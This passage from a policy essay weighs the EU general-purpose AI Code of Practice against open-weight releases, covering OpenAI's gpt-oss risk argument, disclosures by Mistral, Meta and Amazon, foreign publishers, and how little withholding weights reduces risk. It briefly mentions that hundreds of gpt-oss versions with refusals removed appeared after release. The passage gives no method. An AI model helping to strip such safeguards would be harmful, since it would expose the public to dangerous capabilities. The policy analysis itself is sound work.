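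OpenAI's account of gpt-oss is the most detailed public example from a signatory, although the Code did not apply to that model. OpenAI argued that the model stayed below its threshold for High capability even after the company fine-tuned it to be dangerous. This argument does not depend on controls after release. In an opinion article, CFG objects that OpenAI relied on its own framework, judged the model against a moving standard and had no external oversight. Outsiders reviewed the testing method, but OpenAI made the decision alone. CFG also notes that hundreds of versions with the refusals removed appeared after the release. This does not undermine OpenAI's argument, which assumed that people would remove the refusals.

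*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI also set out how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. A general account like this can show that a company has the right procedures, but justifying a release requires test results for the particular model.

Mistral AI had published much less by July 2025. According to *Beyond the Binary*, it had a framework for moderating inputs but no further capability testing. Input moderation works on a company's own service, so it gives no assurance about downloaded copies. Meta, which has not signed the Code, had a more developed framework but released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against that framework.

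Amazon's Ergo is a more demanding case. Amazon is a signatory, and Ergo performs about as well overall as the best closed models of June, so it is very likely to count as a model with systemic risk. If it does, Amazon must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable when the weights are public. That report would be much better evidence of whether a signatory can comply than any general framework.

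### Does the Code matter if foreign publishers ignore it?

The practical objection is that restraint by signatories achieves little if a company elsewhere publishes equally capable weights. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet, so the EU's most detailed rules bind "only its signatories". Article 55 also binds foreign providers that place models on the EU market, but the Commission has little power over a company with no money or staff in Europe.

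Companies have already reached very different decisions about comparable models. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. *Beyond the Binary* points out that an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, whose weights were public, scored higher on general benchmarks. (As it also acknowledges, those benchmarks do not measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous in biology.)

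How much a provider reduces risk by withholding a model's weights depends on how capable that model is compared with the best public one, because attackers can use any public model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Ergo on Raschka's index, so if Amazon had kept Ergo's weights private, the best overall score available to attackers would have been the same, although Ergo might be better at some particular dangerous task. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the best public score would rise from 337 to 368.

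Companies whose models are weaker than the best public model therefore reduce risk very little by withholding their weights. If the Code made European and American companies publish less, dependence on Chinese models would also probably grow. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* observes that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models already dominate the use of open weights worldwide, and warns that adopting them uncritically would replace one foreign dependency with another.

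One reply is that other countries may copy the EU's rules. CSET suggests that the Code, as a minimum standard of practice, may indicate which norms will shape global expectations. There is little sign of this yet. In the jurisdictions the *Mapping* study examined, fewer than one in three provisions applied to a model before its release, which is when rules on open weights matter most. According to Uuk, the EU is also pursuing an international agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes the American midterm results will make one easier to reach.

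The stronger reply is that the Code already covers the companies whose decisions matter most. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it, and their best closed models are more capable than any model people can download. An exemption for open weights would help less advanced publishers, but it would also free the leading companies to release the weights of models much more capable than those attackers have now.
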